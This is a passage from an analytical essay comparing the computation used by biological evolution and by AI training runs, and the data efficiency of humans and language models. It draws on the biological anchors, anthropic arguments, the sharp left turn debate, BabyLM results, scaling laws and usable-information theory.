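| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 10³⁵ | 3×10¹⁶ | 3×10⁵¹ |

The choice of neuron model alone changes the total by a factor of up to 10¹⁰. Estimates of the number of nematodes span a factor of 100, and the two estimates of the duration differ by a factor of three, mostly because of rounding. Cotra's figure agrees with the recalculated low end only because both assume that very few operations per neuron are enough. Nobody knows how much of what a neuron does matters for intelligence, so more careful counts of worms and insects would hardly narrow the range. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) proposes 1.79×10⁴⁰ FLOP, based on a revised thermodynamic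 estimate. This is a little under a fifth of Cotra's figure, a small change compared with the effect of the neuron model.

### What the totals leave out

These totals cover only nervous systems. Evolution also depended on animals' bodies and a physically realistic environment, and a simulation would have to compute both. Simulating the environment down to its particles would take a hopelessly large amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom think this is unlikely to be necessary, because an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning could be a better place to evolve intelligence than a copy of nature. A short test might also measure an animal's competence with far fewer operations than simulating its whole life. Using robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but they would have to run in real time, so repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions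 of years.

Cotra mentions that her count also omits whatever preceded true neurons, as well as the simulation of DNA, which might take more compute than simulating the nervous system in animals with very few neurons. She didn't try to correct for these omissions. She also saw fairly simple ways to improve on evolution, but she left the anchor at 10⁴¹ and hoped that the errors would roughly offset each other.

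### Why the figure might be an upper bound

Shulman and Bostrom trace the basic argument to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, probably with less effort. Cotra likewise uses the evolution anchor mainly as an upper bound. She gives about a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 methods, but only a 10% chance that the anchor is the best guide to the amount needed.

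Her main evidence is how much AI systems have already done with very little compute. AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Evolution, at 10²⁵ FLOP per second, would use that much in a hundredth of a second. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. The comparison favors training, because people designed AlphaStar's network and evolution had no such help. But a gap of eighteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) would still be large after sizable corrections of this kind.

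A designed search could also avoid some obvious waste in natural evolution. Population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, not on what would save computation. Luck has a large effect on which animals survive, whereas a designed test could measure the desired ability directly. The same lethal mutations also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say it is unclear whether avoiding such waste would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's figure, these savings would leave 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform the last of these in one second, so the range rules out almost nothing.

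### Most of the computation bought something else

Natural selection favours traits that help animals leave more offspring, and intelligence often doesn't. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Much of the selection on animals has gone into other traits, such as immune defences against constantly evolving parasites. Searches with different objectives are generally hard to compare, but here we can at least tell the direction of the error. If most of the 10⁴¹ FLOP went into something other than intelligence, the figure is a poor estimate of the compute needed to produce intelligence, but a safer upper bound.

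Cotra's choice of animal has the same effect. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was also an ancestor of nematodes. Nearly all the nematodes in the calculation therefore lived on a separate branch from the one that led to humans. Humans inherited nothing from their brains, though they may have affected the evolution of our ancestors as food, parasites or competitors.

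The total also depends heavily on the starting point. Someone who could start from an ape's brain would need to repeat only the past two million years of evolution. Before agriculture, fewer than ten million people were alive at any time. If ten million brains had each performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for those two million years, that would come to about 6×10³⁵ FLOP, or 1/160,000 of the evolution anchor.

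### Luck that observers can't see

The upper bound assumes that evolution would probably produce human-level intelligence on another Earth too. We can't infer this from its success here, because only planets where it succeeded have people to ask the question. If only one Earth-like planet in a million ever produced such intelligence, a faithful simulation of evolution would have to run a million times on average, which would raise the compute required from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom also consider a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and any people who evolved against those odds would still look back on a successful history, as we do. Unlike the objection about reproduction, this one means the bound could be too low.

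One reply relies on the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle which treats your existence as evidence for theories that predict more observers like you. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations as in the extreme case, so under this principle someone who starts out undecided between the two should consider easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. However, the principle also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many such observers must become certain of it, which makes the principle weak support for a claim about biology.

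The main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, treats you as a random pick from the observers who actually exist. All of them come from planets where evolution succeeded, so its success here is not evidence about the odds. The evidence has to come from details that our existence didn't require. For example, octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently of us, since our last common ancestor was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately. Our existence didn't depend on any of this, so getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals probably didn't take unusual luck.

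The worm itself may have been an unlikely product of evolution, though. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, and an obscure feature of that ancestor could have made all the later brains possible. Octopuses and crows also don't show that the final step to human intelligence was easy. No other living species has reached human intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first.

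The timing of evolution provides another clue. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If n hard steps must happen in order on a planet that is habitable for a time T, then among the planets where all of them happen, the share that finish by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion, so t/T is 0.8. With 7 hard steps, 21% of successful planets would finish as early as ours did. With 20 steps it would be 1.2%, and with 100 steps about one in five billion. So luck can't have helped evolution at hundreds of points, but the formula doesn't limit how unlikely each step was. On the planets that succeed, a step that takes a trillion years on average looks the same as one that takes ten billion. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how a single lucky step could have supplied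 most of the complexity of human intelligence, while ordinary selection supplied the rest.

The physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same dates. The typical time for intelligence to evolve has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared sooner. Carter therefore concluded that it is much longer and that intelligence rarely evolves on planets like ours.

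Only luck in the design of brains would increase the compute needed to repeat evolution from the first neurons. If luck was needed for the origin of life or of complex cells, programmers can skip those steps, because they don't have to reinvent metabolism to run a neural network. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes luck in brain design less likely over much of the time since the first neurons, so the upper bound seems plausible to me, but there may still have been one or two very unlikely steps.

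### Whether the figure predicts anything

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects using such figures to forecast AI. He recalls someone telling him in about 2006 that human-level AI must be far away because evolution had used around 10⁴³ operations. He compares this to predicting that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, which is about the power a human brain uses. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that prediction to make sense, and he argues that evolution and AI researchers also use computation too differently for a useful comparison.

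He also argues that the 2006 figure was bound to be too high. The compute needed for AI falls as people learn more about building it, and that knowledge mostly grows. Anyone in 2006 could therefore have expected researchers to find a method that needed less compute than repeating evolution, without knowing that it would be gradient descent. Even on the same function, switching from random perturbations to backpropagation can make optimization hundreds of millions of times as compute-efficient.

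This argument supports using the figure as an upper bound, since it implies that the figure is too high. Cotra also expected that a method using less compute would work. She and Yudkowsky disagree about whether biological figures should influence a forecast at all, and Alexander, reviewing how her forecast fared, gives each of them some credit. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, which now looks too late. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year, while the later estimate was 200%. That fits Yudkowsky's point that growing knowledge matters more than the biological starting figure. But Alexander also finds that progress has been smooth and measurable in terms of compute, without the change of paradigm that he had taken Yudkowsky to expect. Removing every anchor except the most plausible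 one, a brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days, would hardly have changed the forecast, so the evolution anchor neither caused the main error nor helped much.

### Learning that died with each generation

Evolution was two searches, one inside the other, although the figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP treats it as one. Natural selection was a slow outer loop that shaped animals' brains, and the learning that each animal did during its life was a fast inner loop. Some writers on AI risk think gradient descent could similarly produce a learner inside an AI system that gains abilities far faster than training can add them, as human civilisation did within a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. They call this jump the sharp left turn.

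*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that human abilities grew suddenly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI training. If a brain adjusts its synapses once a second, it makes about 600 million adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection changes the species' genes once. When the generation dies, its learning is lost and only a slight genetic change remains. Once people could pass on through culture what they had learned, knowledge accumulated, and their abilities grew suddenly without a sudden improvement in the brain. In gradient descent, each update builds on the last, so progress isn't lost in this way. On this account, most of the computation counted in the evolution anchor went into learning that was lost when the animals died.

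*We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, calls part of this account misleading about evolutionary history. Animals were already passing on information through culture as well as genes before humans existed. Crows, for instance, pass on ways of using tools, as Shulman and Bostrom mention, but they haven't developed a civilisation. Culture alone therefore can't explain the human jump, and something must have made human culture accumulate when other animals' culture didn't. If that was a small improvement in the brain, the case for sudden jumps regains some of its strength.

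AI systems also lose some of what they learn. A language model can work out how to solve a problem during a conversation, but its weights don't change, so the next conversation starts without that knowledge. An efficient way to keep such discoveries might produce a jump like the one Pope describes, though probably a smaller one, because pretraining already gives the model much of what human culture has written down.

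In a reply to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question by CuriousApe11 (2023), Charlie Steiner suggests that future AI systems may do a lot of meta-learning, in which training shapes how a system learns, and that evolution would then be a better analogy than human learning. In another reply, Steven Byrnes says he thinks evolution mainly designed a learning algorithm, which then acquires most of a person's abilities during life. He contrasts this with the view of psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think more of those abilities come from the genome, so that evolution has already supplied much of what a person needs before learning begins. If Byrnes is right, an AI developer who already has a good learning algorithm can skip most of what evolution had to find.

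## A human lifetime against a training run

If evolution mainly designed a learning algorithm, as Byrnes thinks, the closest human counterpart to a training run is what one person learns between birth and adulthood. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. That works out to 15 hours a day for 18 years, or nearly every waking hour. He puts the training data of the most capable language models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a millionfold.

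Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's 200 million, and a ratio of a million would require 200 trillion. Among models whose developers have disclosed the amount of training data, Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times a person's total, and Llama 4 Scout trained on 40 trillion, 200,000 times that total.

The human figure is uncertain too. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, cite studies in which children process syntax like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, give a "generous upper estimate" of 1.4 billion tokens in ten years. That would take 400 tokens a minute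 for 16 hours a day, which is faster than most people talk.

| Human exposure | Words or tokens | 40 trillion tokens ÷ exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Up to age five | 50 million | 800,000 |
| Enough to acquire language | under 100 million | over 400,000 |
| Up to adulthood (Patel) | 200 million | 200,000 |
| Ten years, upper estimate | 1.4 billion | 29,000 |

Even the most generous estimate gives a ratio in the tens of thousands. But no row measures the human and the model against the same target. A five-year-old can't write software, and no adult knows as much about as many subjects as a model trained on 40 trillion tokens.

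Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed three to four orders of magnitude more data, even if the teenager's previous 16 years count as training. Those 16 years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its driving software switched on, which at 30 miles an hour is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times as many. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles took only about 70 times as many hours as the teenager's 16 years, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both ratios are rough because miles driven are a poor measure of miles trained on.

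### What a child sees

Children also learn from what they see, and in bits this far exceeds what they hear. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. From recordings of guinea-pig retinas, Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. The two eyes see much the same scene, so together they might supply 12 million. By the age of 12, a child has been awake for about 2×10⁸ seconds:

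1.2×10⁷ bits per second × 2×10⁸ seconds = 2.4×10¹⁵ bits

At 4 bits per token, a corpus of 40 trillion tokens holds 1.6×10¹⁴ bits, so the child's eyes have delivered 15 times as much information. The ratio would be 60 if each token held 1 bit, as Thinking Machines assume, and about 4 if each token counted as the 16 bits it takes to store.

Measured this way, the child has more data than the model, but most of these bits repeat what the brain already knows. Gwern (2026), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, gives the example of sitting in a room and staring at a computer screen. He calls the raw bit rate meaningless, because attempts to measure the content of images, video or sound usually find the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel accordingly puts all sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A hundred billion would be about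 260 tokens for every waking second, or roughly one new picture a second. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens is 400 times as large. A young person has therefore seen anywhere from 15 times as much data as a model to 1/400 as much, depending on how redundant the sensory data is assumed to be.

Looking at people who can't see avoids this problem. Byrnes thinks that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. If so, a child blind from birth receives less than 2.4×10¹³ bits (about a seventh of the text corpus) by the age of 12. Yet blind and deafblind people are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Gwern, more cautiously, says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, though their ability to solve unfamiliar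 problems often remains normal.

This seems a strong argument against the quantity of visual data as the explanation, but some contact with the world could still make each word more informative. A child who already knows about animals can attach the word "zebra" to a striped, horse-like animal the first time they hear it, while a model trained only on text has to work out what a zebra is from other words. Blind children get such contact through touch and movement.

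If this mattered greatly for current models, adding images should help them learn language, but there is little sign that it does. Gwern notes that training on several kinds of data has had little effect on how quickly a model's loss falls. In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of data, no entry in the track with images beat the organisers' baselines. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) still found such models difficult to train, but they suspect that the track's design may be partly responsible.

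### What fits in a genome

A common objection to the comparison is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution has already trained them. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the largest models take up terabytes.

The genome is smaller still, with a capacity of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure for the largest ones, takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, as much as 13,000 genomes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing just one bit for each would take 17,000 genomes, so evolution can't have set their strengths one by one.

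But a short description can save a lot of data. Suppose a learner has to predict a quantity that is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, with no noise. Without other knowledge, it needs 1,000 examples to find the weights. If only ten inputs matter and the learner inherits knowledge of which ones, it needs only ten examples, a hundredth as many. There are 2.6×10²³ ways to choose ten inputs from 1,000, so specifying which ten matter takes log₂(2.6×10²³) ≈ 78 bits, or just under ten bytes.

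The learner could also inherit only the rule that ten inputs matter, which takes fewer bits. Eleven examples would then typically be enough in principle, because a wrong set of ten inputs can fit ten examples but almost never the eleventh. But the learner might have to check all 2.6×10²³ sets, so it would need fewer samples but an enormous amount of computation.

Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings and loss functions for learning, and he cites the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who considers the loss functions the more important discovery. An inborn reward for novelty is one such loss function. Agent57, a program with a built-in reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are so rare that many earlier programs failed.

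So the genome is too small for evolution to have trained the brain's weights, as one version of the objection claims, but its size doesn't limit how much data evolution's contribution saves. But human infants show few signs of ready-made skills. Gwern points out that some prey animals can run within hours of birth, while a child takes more than 5,000 hours to crawl. If evolution gave people a large head start, it is probably mostly in general rules for learning.

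### Games with the familiar cues removed

People bring to a new task what they inherited and what they learned in childhood. Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much this knowledge helps by changing the look of a simple platform game. They drew its objects as plain blocks, added distracting blocks, hid which surfaces and ladders were usable, made similar things look different, or turned the picture by 90 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways.

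Several of these changes slowed players substantially on their own. Masking the main cues about objects together raised the time people took to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising what worked. A reinforcement-learning agent, tested on a smaller game of the same kind, did about as well without most of these cues as with them, because it had never used them.

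Familiar cues therefore cut playing time by at least a factor of ten. The experiment can't separate what people inherited from what they learned, and even in the hardest version, players still knew that objects persist and that actions have causes. Tsividis and colleagues (2021) instead built assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program, which then learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people.

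Comparisons between people and networks that start from random weights don't account for this head start. AlphaStar learned StarCraft from about 18 years of recorded human games, followed by an estimated 13,300 years of play against itself. A person can become competitive in less than a year.

Better algorithms can also make up for part of the missing knowledge. EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from random weights and makes 100,000 decisions in each Atari game, which takes about two hours in real time. That is 400,000 frames, compared with the billion that evolution strategies used. The program learns a model of the game, simulates the results of promising moves before it acts, and goes back over old experience as its model improves.

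EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 over 26 games, with a median of 1.29, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score. A few very high scores raise the average considerably, such as 62,000 points in *Asterix* against a person's 8,500. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. On *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore, it scored 100 points against a person's 70,000 or so. People probably do well on such games because they already have some idea of what is worth exploring.

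Byrnes objects to counting only two hours. The program AlphaZero learned board games by playing some 40 million games against itself. If a later version learned the rules from 100 real games and played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how the program learns. He argues that a person replaying a memory hardly attends to anything else, so the replay takes the place of new experience. Counting only real experience suits a robot maker, who pays for each real trial, and by that count EfficientZero V2 is about as sample-efficient as a person on many games. It would be much less efficient if simulated experience were also counted.

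### How much a larger model could save

Larger models learn more from each token, as Kaplan and colleagues found, and the brain may simply be a very large network. With Patel's figures, its 100 trillion synapses are 20 times the 5 trillion parameters of the largest models. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained a model named Chinchilla, proposed a formula for the loss L that can test how far size alone would go:

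L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data.

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means 1% less data. The budget is well spent when this exchange no longer changes the loss, which happens when

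α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term is then β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term. It could therefore reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data D′, for which

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, unlimited parameters cut the data needed by a factor of 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) corrected the fit to about 0.35 and 0.37, which makes the factor 7. With either set, a model 20 times as large would cut the data needed by a factor of about 4. Patel concludes that size can't explain the human advantage, since dividing 200,000 by 8.5 still leaves about 24,000. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, but the limit holds for any number.

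However, his limit applies only when developers split their compute budget optimally between parameters and data. They often train a smaller model on much more data, because it costs less to run afterwards. Such a model has a larger parameter term relative to its data term, so adding parameters would save more data. For a model trained on ten times the optimal amount of data for its size, the formula gives a saving of about 29 times. Lee and colleagues mention Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters that was trained on 1,200 times the optimal amount. An infinitely large model could match it with a thousandth of the data or less, though its loss is easier to match because such a small model has a high loss.

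Extrapolating the formula this far is disputed. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, and Gwern finds essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion. He asks at what size models stop becoming more sample-efficient, and why nobody knows. The formula also describes training on mostly fresh text, and he argues that it needn't hold for other ways of training. For example, going through the same text up to four times works almost as well as using an equal amount of fresh text. The formula could also overestimate how well huge models do with little data, because they may memorise their training text and predict new text badly.

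Model size probably matters more in self-driving cars. The computer in recent Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, or about 1/3,000 as many as the brain has synapses. If the parameter term for such a small model is already above the target loss, no amount of data will bring the model down to the target, and the efficiency ratio is infinite. The limits of the cars' computers may be as much a reason for their enormous training mileage as the learning algorithm is.

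### Language models on a child's ration of words

BabyLM comes closer to a controlled comparison. Participants train a model from scratch on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and since 2025 they may go over this text at most ten times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules don't restrict FLOP. Participants can therefore use as much computation as they like to learn more from each word.

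A common test of these models is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the comparison by Bazin and colleagues, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and the combined answers of 20 people reach 96%.

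Ten times as much text therefore added 5 points. If the trend continued, reaching 90% would take about 630 million words, or 13 times as many as a five-year-old has heard. Two scores can't establish a trend, but a ratio of 13 is far below 800,000. Much of the text that frontier models train on evidently serves purposes other than teaching basic grammar.

The models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists discuss most. GPT-2, an older design, scored 65% on a test set that focuses on these constructions after training on 10 million words. It was barely better than guessing at forming questions, and increasing the text to 50 million words didn't help. If more text never helps, a ratio for question formation has no finite value.

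BabyLM's word limits also understate how much text the models process. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers first allowed unlimited passes, arguing that people can return to their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify this assumption. Charpentier and colleagues, who organised the 2025 edition, accept that dozens or hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child.

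The results also count against some simple explanations of why children learn so quickly. Children hear speech adapted to them, but GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether it had trained on transcripts of conversations with children or on Wikipedia. Training on simple material before difficult material didn't produce consistent gains either. In 2025, a new track let models learn from a teacher model's feedback, but scores were generally higher in the track without a teacher. The best methods overall changed the architecture or the training objective. Gwern doubts that children's freedom to choose what they learn explains much, since they often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

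Children may still benefit from all of these things in ways that current models can't. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the two learn differently. Most of this evidence is also about English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 edition adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition with up to 102 million words of Chinese.

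### Learning one more thing

The ratios so far compare everything a person has learned with everything a model has. Someone teaching either of them a new skill needs the marginal ratio, which compares only the additional training each requires. Patel argues that this ratio is also large, so evolution's head start can't explain the whole gap. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but developers hire at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes for models that have already finished pretraining. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with GRPO makes hundreds or thousands of attempts. But Patel doesn't measure a person and a pretrained model on the same new skill, so he doesn't provide a figure for the marginal ratio.

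The ratio would depend on whether the model learns in its weights or in its context. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and it often lets a large model adopt a new notation after one example or use an unfamiliar software library after reading its documentation once. It is far more sample-efficient than pretraining, but Lee and colleagues say that people still do substantially better.

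Their own method, which they call sleep, narrows the gap by using more computation. After each block of text, their model goes over the block again to improve the data that a transformer stores for every earlier token. With one extra pass, it predicted unfamiliar code as well as an ordinary model that had seen 2.10 times as much preceding text, and training took about twice as much computation. With three extra passes, it matched an ordinary model that had seen 2.39 times as much, and training took about four times as much computation. The model was worse than the ordinary one at the start of a text and better later on, so it seems to rely more on what it has just read and less on what it learned in pretraining.

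A model needs a lot of training data before it can learn a new skill in context, from a few examples in its prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models this way, but found that the ability doesn't emerge reliably from so little training text. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 12 times what Patel's adult has heard and read.

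Permanent learning, in the weights, is harder. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) describes it as "data hungry" and presents a method that needs as few as three example queries. The method starts from written instructions or knowledge, generates many more queries, and pairs each with only the parts of the text that apply to it. The model then learns to answer without the text as it would with it. This is sample-efficient if only the real queries count as samples, but the model also trains on the synthetic ones.

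Large language models are more sample-efficient than people at some tasks. Gwern notes that they routinely memorise whole pages after training on them once, which almost nobody can do without special techniques.

### A better algorithm or more computation

The gap is quite different when measured in computation. The table uses Cotra's guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the human brain, over 18 years, and the earlier extrapolation of 2×10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training runs of 2026. It also assumes that such a run uses 40 trillion tokens.

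| | Person aged 18 | Training run | Run ÷ person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2×10⁸ | 4×10¹³ | 200,000 |
| FLOP | 5.7×10²³ | 2×10²⁶ | 350 |
| FLOP per token | 2.8×10¹⁵ | 5×10¹² | 1/570 |

On these figures, the brain does 570 times as much computation per word as the training run, so it saves far more on data than on computation. The figure for the brain's speed is a guess that could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and it includes the computation used for seeing, moving and everything else the brain does.

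Byrnes thinks the brain has a much better algorithm that researchers haven't yet found. He agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours at the wheel with all of Waymo's data, because the teenager also has years of other experience. As a fairer test, he proposes giving any general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then letting it drive real cars for 30 hours. He argues that no existing algorithm would become a competent driver this way, since companies would have found this far easier than what they do now. He also guesses that human-level AI would need only one gaming GPU, even for training from scratch. At roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, such a GPU would perform 5.7×10²² FLOP in 18 years, or 1/3,500 of the compute used in the largest training runs.

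Byrnes's driving example is persuasive evidence that something is missing, though a car's small computer might also explain part of the failure. It is weak evidence of how much computation the missing algorithm would take, and he bases his guess mainly on what he thinks the brain computes. EfficientZero V2, sleep and SIEVE all need fewer samples because they do more computation on each one. An exception is *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), in which a model first learned to predict patterns on a grid that followed simple hidden rules. About 160 million tokens of these patterns made later training on text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. This saved both data and computation, but the gain is small compared with a factor of thousands.

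Gwern doubts that the brain has a special learning rule. None of the many rules that researchers have proposed for neurons has done better than backpropagation, and the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain, without an obvious new mechanism. He suggests instead that the difference lies in size and training. He speculatively proposes training a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of very diverse text. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, would repeatedly rise to high values and fall again.

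The idea draws on grokking, an effect in small networks that learn arithmetic. Such a network first memorises its training examples and fails on all others. If training continues long enough, with pressure to keep the weights small, the network sometimes finds a general method that also solves new examples. Gwern thinks ordinary training leaves language models stuck at a solution that depends too much on memorising, and that large steps could "catapult" a big enough model out of it. This might also explain why people generalise well but remember little of what they read.

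A single pass over 100 million tokens with 100 trillion parameters would take 6×10²² FLOP, and the largest training runs use enough compute for about 3,300 such passes. Gwern suggests starting with small-scale arithmetic. Researchers would hold out the hardest problems for testing and look for a training schedule that makes the error on them fall faster as training grows, even if the model is still worse on average. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because he expects such models to perform badly until late in training.

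## What a ratio means when the objectives differ

A person and a training run have different objectives and start with different knowledge, so the ratio of the amounts of data they use doesn't show which is the better learner. The table lists this comparison with the other six.

| Comparison | Same objective? | Same starting point? | Unit | Reported ratio | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
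| ES ÷ backpropagation, handwritten digits | Yes | Yes | FLOP to reach 97% accuracy | at least 3,300 | Backpropagation is the better method on this task |
| ES ÷ GRPO, Countdown | Yes | Yes | FLOP per run | 1/4 in one experiment, 2.7 in another | A ranking for each set-up, on the resource it matched |
| GRPO ÷ GEPA, six tasks | Yes | Yes, but only GEPA reads written feedback | Rollouts per run | 3.4 to 13 | GEPA, with its feedback, is ahead on most of these tasks |
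| Next-token prediction ÷ reinforcement learning | No | No | Most bits per token | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | Rewards carry little information; learning speed is left open |
| Natural selection ÷ next-token prediction | No | No | Bits per evaluation | 1/10,000 to 2 | No ranking |
| Evolution ÷ largest training runs | No | No | FLOP | 500 trillion | An upper bound on the compute needed, if evolution wasn't lucky |
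| Training run ÷ person | No | No | Tokens | 200,000 | Some learner can manage with far less text |

Where two methods share an objective and a starting point, a ratio ranks them on that task. Where they don't, it mixes the efficiency of the search with the difficulty of the problem and the value of what the searcher already knew. In an idealised case,

samples needed = (bits the target requires − bits already known) / bits gained per sample

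Suppose learner A's target requires 1,000 bits. A already has 900 and gains 1 bit per sample, so it needs 100 samples. Learner B's target requires 10,000 bits, and B starts with none but gains 10 bits per sample, so it needs 1,000 samples. A looks ten times as sample-efficient, although B gains ten times as many bits from each sample.

### Why raw bits can't serve as the exchange rate

The formula works only if the bits carry information about the target. A random decimal digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, compared with 1 bit for a token of ordinary text, but reading a million random digits does not help anyone predict the next one.

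Counting only the bits that a learner absorbs doesn't solve the problem, because a learner can memorise the digits. Neural networks do this readily. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) cites image classifiers that reached 100% accuracy on training images with random labels.

A measure in raw bits can also include information that an observer has no way to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of messages intercepted from an enemy and encrypted with a cipher that unlimited computation could break. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted text holds as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does.

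### Information a limited observer can use

Xu and colleagues propose choosing a set V of predictors that the observer is able to run. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss any of them can achieve when predicting Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest when they do see X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. The two can differ when V is smaller. Suppose X is the results of two coin tosses and Y is whether they match. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, can only guess Y, so X gives it 0 usable bits. A small neural network can represent the rule, so X gives it 1 bit. Adding a third input for whether the coins match gives logistic regression the full bit too. Computing that input from X creates usable information, whereas computation can't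 increase Shannon's mutual information.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) says a key strength of this framework is that it allows many comparisons on a common scale. But the scale is common only while V stays the same, since the coins are worth 0 bits or 1 depending on the predictor. Comparing evolution with gradient descent would require one V for both and one Y for both to predict. The measure also ignores the data and time needed to learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that V restricts the computation for running a predictor but not the time it takes to find one. X is worth 1 bit whether the network needs ten examples or ten million to learn the rule about the coins.

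### Learning as compression

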